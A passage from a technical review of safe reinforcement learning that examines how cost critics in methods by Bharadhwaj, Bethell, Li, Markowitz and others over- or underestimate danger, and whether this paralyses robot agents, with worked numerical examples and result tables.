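In their tasks a failure ends the episode, so the critic $Q_C(s,a)$ predicts the probability of failing after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training minimises

$$\kappa\Bigl(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $y$ is the usual target (the failure signal plus the discounted prediction for the next state). The last term fits the critic to its target. The first raises the prediction for actions that the current policy would choose, and the second lowers it for actions in the stored data. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of both.

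If the critic kept a separate entry for each action in each state, the loss would be smallest at

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \kappa\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a|s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the stored actions in state $s$. Suppose there are two actions and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the value used in the experiments. If the policy now chooses one of them 60% of the time but it makes up only 40% of the data, its predicted failure probability is 25 percentage points too high. The other action's is about 17 points too low. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the prediction is about 8 points too high.

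The critic therefore exaggerates the cost of actions the agent has recently started taking more often. If the stored data match the current policy, the two terms cancel and there is no exaggeration.

The formula cannot directly inflate the predicted cost of every action in a state, because some action is always at least as common in the data as it is under the policy. But each target includes the average prediction for the next state, which is inflated, so the error can still reach every action through the targets.

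### When no action passes the threshold

The agent uses the critic to screen its actions. It samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if

$$Q_C(s,a) \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. Otherwise it samples again.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. Suppose a car has three actions, and inflation from later states adds 0.03 percentage points to each prediction:

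| Action | True failure probability | Predicted failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drive forward | 0.010% | 0.040% |
| Turn | 0.005% | 0.035% |
| Brake | 0.001% | 0.031% |

All three actions are safe enough, but the critic rejects them all. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that if the critic greatly overestimates danger, the search for a permitted action might never end, and the program would stop executing the policy. To avoid this, the agent gives up after 100 tries and takes the action with the lowest predicted danger, which here is braking. If braking looks safest in every state, the car stays where it is, however much reward it could earn by driving.

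An accurate critic can have the same effect. If the recent failure rate is 5%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. In the first round the threshold is zero, because the algorithm starts by setting $\hat V_C$ equal to the limit. The rule is also stricter than its proof requires. The proof only requires an action's extra risk, compared with the policy's average, to be below $\epsilon$, but the rule tests the action's total risk. If the policy fails 1% of the time from a given state, an action that keeps the failure rate at 1% adds no risk, but the rule still rejects it when the threshold is 0.02%.

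A small overestimate also has a large effect on the policy update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that an average overestimate of $\Delta$ lowers the effective limit by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 0.03 percentage points lowers a 3% limit to zero.

### Fewer failures without a large loss of reward

These calculations suggest that the method should often paralyse its agents, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not report any paralysis. They tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car had to navigate among traps, a robot arm had to push a block in two settings, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The failure rate during training was up to 50% lower than with earlier methods. The reward was comparable to or higher than that of the other agents, even though one of them had no constraint.

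Making the agents more cautious by lowering the permitted failure probability reduced failures but slowed learning. The researchers acknowledge that, without additional help, the method will fail on tasks that are hard to solve, for example because the robot is unstable.

It's not clear how much the critics overestimated danger. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often at first, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to early errors in the critic. A critic designed to overestimate danger was therefore missing some of it. They also tried $\kappa$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. The exaggeration in the formula above is proportional to $\kappa$, so a hundredfold change should have mattered if exaggeration controlled the agent's behaviour. Perhaps the stored data resembled the current policy so closely that the two terms mostly cancelled. Comparing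 predicted with actual failure rates would have settled this, but the paper contains no such comparison.

The proof that the policy stays safe after every update requires the critic to overestimate by at least $2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on average, where $\delta$ limits how far one update can change the policy. At the settings used in the experiments, this is about 28, but a predicted probability can't be 28 too high. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the evidence that the method is safe is the measured failure rate.

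### Conservatism that depends on uncertainty

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics often inflate or flatten the predicted cost everywhere. The policy learns from differences in predicted cost, so a flat prediction gives it little information about which direction to update. Their Uncertain Safety Critic is meant to be conservative only where its predictions are uncertain and the cost is high.

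For each stored action, the method computes a score $u$ for how much the critic's parameters would change if that piece of data changed slightly. A high score means that the critic has little other evidence to rely on. The score becomes a weight,

$$\tilde u = \log(1+u)\,\bigl(1 + \mathbf{1}[Q_C(s,a) > \bar Q_C]\bigr),$$

where $\bar Q_C$ is the average prediction in the batch. A well-understood action with $u = 0.1$ and a below-average cost gets a weight of about 0.1. An uncertain one with $u = 3$ and an above-average cost gets about 2.8, so the penalty affects it almost 30 times as strongly.

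The penalty itself is

$$\log\sum_{a'}\exp z(s,a') - z(s,a),$$

where $z$ is the predicted cost, rescaled within the batch, and the actions $a'$ are random alternatives. Minimising this raises the predicted cost of the recorded action and lowers that of the alternatives. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss does the opposite for recorded actions. If the code follows the printed formula, the Uncertain Safety Critic makes untried actions look safer, which would encourage a stuck agent to move.

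A further step refines the critic's most uncertain predictions by interpolating from similar cases with low uncertainty. Without this step, rewards were similar on most tasks, but costs were higher on all of them.

To check the predictions, Bethell and colleagues compared maps of predicted cost with the ground truth in CarGoal2, the level-2 goal task for Car. They measured how far the slope of the predicted cost was from the true slope, as a mean squared error:

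| Critic | Error in slope |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 |
| Conservative | 1.95 |
| Uncertain | 0.10 |

The uncertain critic's error is 83% lower than the ordinary critic's and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. These figures directly measure how wrong cost critics can be, but they don't show whether the critics overestimate or underestimate cost, because a squared error has no sign and the slope of the predictions is a poor guide to their level. Suppose the true cost at three points on the way to a hazard is 0, 2 and 4. A critic that predicts 10, 12 and 14 greatly overestimates the danger but gets the slope exactly right, while one that predicts 0, 1 and 2 underestimates the danger and gets the slope wrong. The conservative critic's large error could therefore come from predictions that are too high, too low, or both in different places.

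### Wrong slopes in agents that still moved

The rewards and costs show whether the errors affected the agents' performance. Each cell lists the average reward, then the average cost. FetchReach is a robot-arm task.

| Task and cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, limit 1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, limit 5 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
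| CarButton1, limit 5 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2, limit 5 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach, limit 5 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah, limit 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

In CarGoal2, where the conservative critic had the worst slope, the critic's large errors did not paralyse its agent. The agent earned 8.65, almost as much as the unconstrained agent's 8.74 and more than the agent with the ordinary critic.

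Bethell and colleagues write that conservative critics lower costs further than ordinary ones but often penalise actions too much. Their results only partly support this. The agent with the conservative critic had a lower cost than the one with the ordinary critic on only two of the six tasks, and it earned more reward on four. It clearly earned less only on FetchReach, where its cost was also higher, so the lower reward did not come with greater safety.

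The agent with the ordinary critic on CarButton2 looks the most overcautious. It stayed under its cost limit but earned 2.48 (published margin ±3.32), compared with 7.51 for the unconstrained agent. The margin is wide enough that some runs may have made hardly any progress. This agent would have been the best to examine for a spurious cost estimate, but Bethell and colleagues measured the critics' errors only in CarGoal2.

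The uncertain critic's agent earned three times as much reward as the ordinary critic's agent on CarButton2, but its cost of 6.32 exceeded the limit, so part of the gain may come from taking risks that the ordinary agent was right to avoid. The abstract's figure of about 40% fewer violations also needs care. On CarButton1, the uncertain critic's agent had a cost 37% lower than the unconstrained agent's but slightly higher than the ordinary agent's.

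### Why critics tend to predict too little cost

Without deliberate conservatism, the usual worry is that critics underestimate cost. Li and colleagues, citing work by Wu and colleagues (2024) on off-policy primal-dual safe reinforcement learning, attribute this to the policy's objective. The policy maximises $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$, so it tends to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

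Suppose two actions have the same reward and each have a true cost of 5, and the critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed, mean-zero errors with a standard deviation of 2. The critic is unbiased for each action, but the agent picks the action with the lower predicted cost, and that prediction averages 3.87. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages 1.92.

The error then spreads back to earlier steps. A shortfall of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

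Taking the minimum over several critics has the same effect. SAC and the similar algorithm TD3 train two reward critics and use the lower prediction as the target for both, because the policy otherwise exploits overestimates of reward. If the two critics each have the same random error as above, the minimum is 1.13 too low on average. This makes the agent pessimistic about reward, but taking the minimum over cost critics would make it optimistic about danger, so a cautious designer would take the maximum instead.

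Li and colleagues use a gentler correction. Their critics predict quantiles of the cost, and the algorithm pools them and discards the lowest ones. If the pooled quantiles are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 14, for example, discarding the two zeros raises the average from 4 to 6.7. The algorithm also discards the highest quantiles of reward, for the same reason.

Missing data can also make a critic too optimistic. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The learned cost model's training data doesn't include the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The agent chooses the unsafe action for its reward. Each real violation raises the Lagrange multiplier, but this doesn't change the agent's choice, because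 the multiplier is applied to the predicted costs, which are both zero.

The agent would make the same choice if the model predicted a cost of 1 for both actions. An equal error for all actions, in either direction, doesn't change their ranking. In a Lagrangian agent, overestimating cost can therefore directly favour staying put only if the overestimate is larger for moving than for staying. A uniform overestimate matters when the algorithm compares the predicted cost with a fixed threshold, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' does. It also matters when the algorithm uses the prediction to adjust the multiplier, as in WCSAC, which McCarthy and colleagues suspect of overestimating cost in the Guarded Maze.

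### Low values when penalties are part of the reward

When a single critic predicts reward and cost together, underestimating the return can also look like exaggerating the danger. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC and TD3 on the level-2 tasks of Safety Gym with a fixed penalty for each unsafe contact. They compared the critics' predictions with the discounted returns the agents received in evaluation episodes. The critics of both algorithms underestimated these returns in every Point and Car task, but the results for Doggo were mixed.

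Across 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty, SAC and TD3 typically collected rewards well only when the penalty was close to zero, and they generally did worse as it grew. With larger penalties, OPAC², the researchers' own algorithm, earned far more reward than either, with somewhat more unsafe contact. SAC and TD3 resembled agents that avoid obstacles too strongly to pursue their goals.

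However, the low predictions do not establish this. As with the low values on the island grid, the critic may be overestimating penalties or underestimating reward. Taking the minimum over two critics lowers the total whether the uncertainty is about penalties or reward, so uncertainty about how to reach the goal produces a low value even if there is none about where the obstacles are.

Markowitz and colleagues attribute the poor performance to what the agents learn first. Primacy bias leads off-policy agents to focus too heavily on whichever part of the reward an unskilled agent can most easily improve. For a robot that can't yet navigate, avoiding contact may well be easier than finding a goal. Errors in the predicted values then further upset the balance between the two parts of the reward.

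Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps reduced the errors and often allowed SAC and TD3 to learn, although usually not as well as OPAC². Resets hardly helped on the island grid. OPAC² does not use a minimum over critics, and its predictions were more accurate, but it also updates its policy differently, so the comparison can't show that the minimum caused the errors.

Markowitz and colleagues also trained constrained versions with separate critics for reward and cost. They set the cost limit at half of what an agent unaware of cost incurs, to keep the task possible. All the agents reached the permitted cost, so none avoided danger altogether. SAC and TD3 always earned more reward with two cost critics than with one, while incurring a similar cost. Errors in predicted cost therefore probably limited reward, but the researchers report only the size of those errors, not their direction.

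### Extra cost that did not stop the agent

Several methods add artificial cost to make agents safer. Li and colleagues describe one, MICE, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. It stores unsafe states and adds cost around them so that the critic overestimates the risk there.

AutoCost, which He, Zhao and Liu published in 2023, searches automatically for an additional cost function. On Safety Gym, agents trained with the extra cost ended up with no violations and earned about as much reward as agents trained with the original cost alone. They kept doing their task even though they learned from costs well above the true ones, so exaggerating danger does not always lead to paralysis.

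The search was for cost functions that work well, so its results are not evidence that exaggerated costs are usually harmless. A cost that rises as the robot approaches a hazard can help it steer around the hazard in time, but a critic's errors are accidental and may raise the predicted cost of the only route to the goal.

### Errors on the path taken and the path avoided

Three of these studies compared learned values with a reference, but none did so for an agent known to be paralysed. Bethell and colleagues measured slopes in one task, with agents that earned good rewards. Markowitz and colleagues measured the direction of the error in many tasks, including some where the agents did badly, but only for reward and penalties combined. Li and colleagues found that their critics underestimated cost early in training, and linked this error to unsafe behaviour rather than inaction.

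Even if critics consistently underestimated cost in such measurements, a paralysed agent could still be overestimating the cost of the route it avoids. In the example with two equally costly actions, the same random errors make the critic underestimate the cost of the chosen action, predicting 3.87 on average, and overestimate the cost of the rejected one, predicting 6.13.

Evaluation episodes, including those in Markowitz and colleagues' comparison, follow the agent's preferred actions, so they mainly reveal underestimates of cost. If the rejected action were the only way to the goal and the cost limit were 5.5, an overestimate would keep the agent in place, even though every cost estimate measured along its own path would be accurate or too low.
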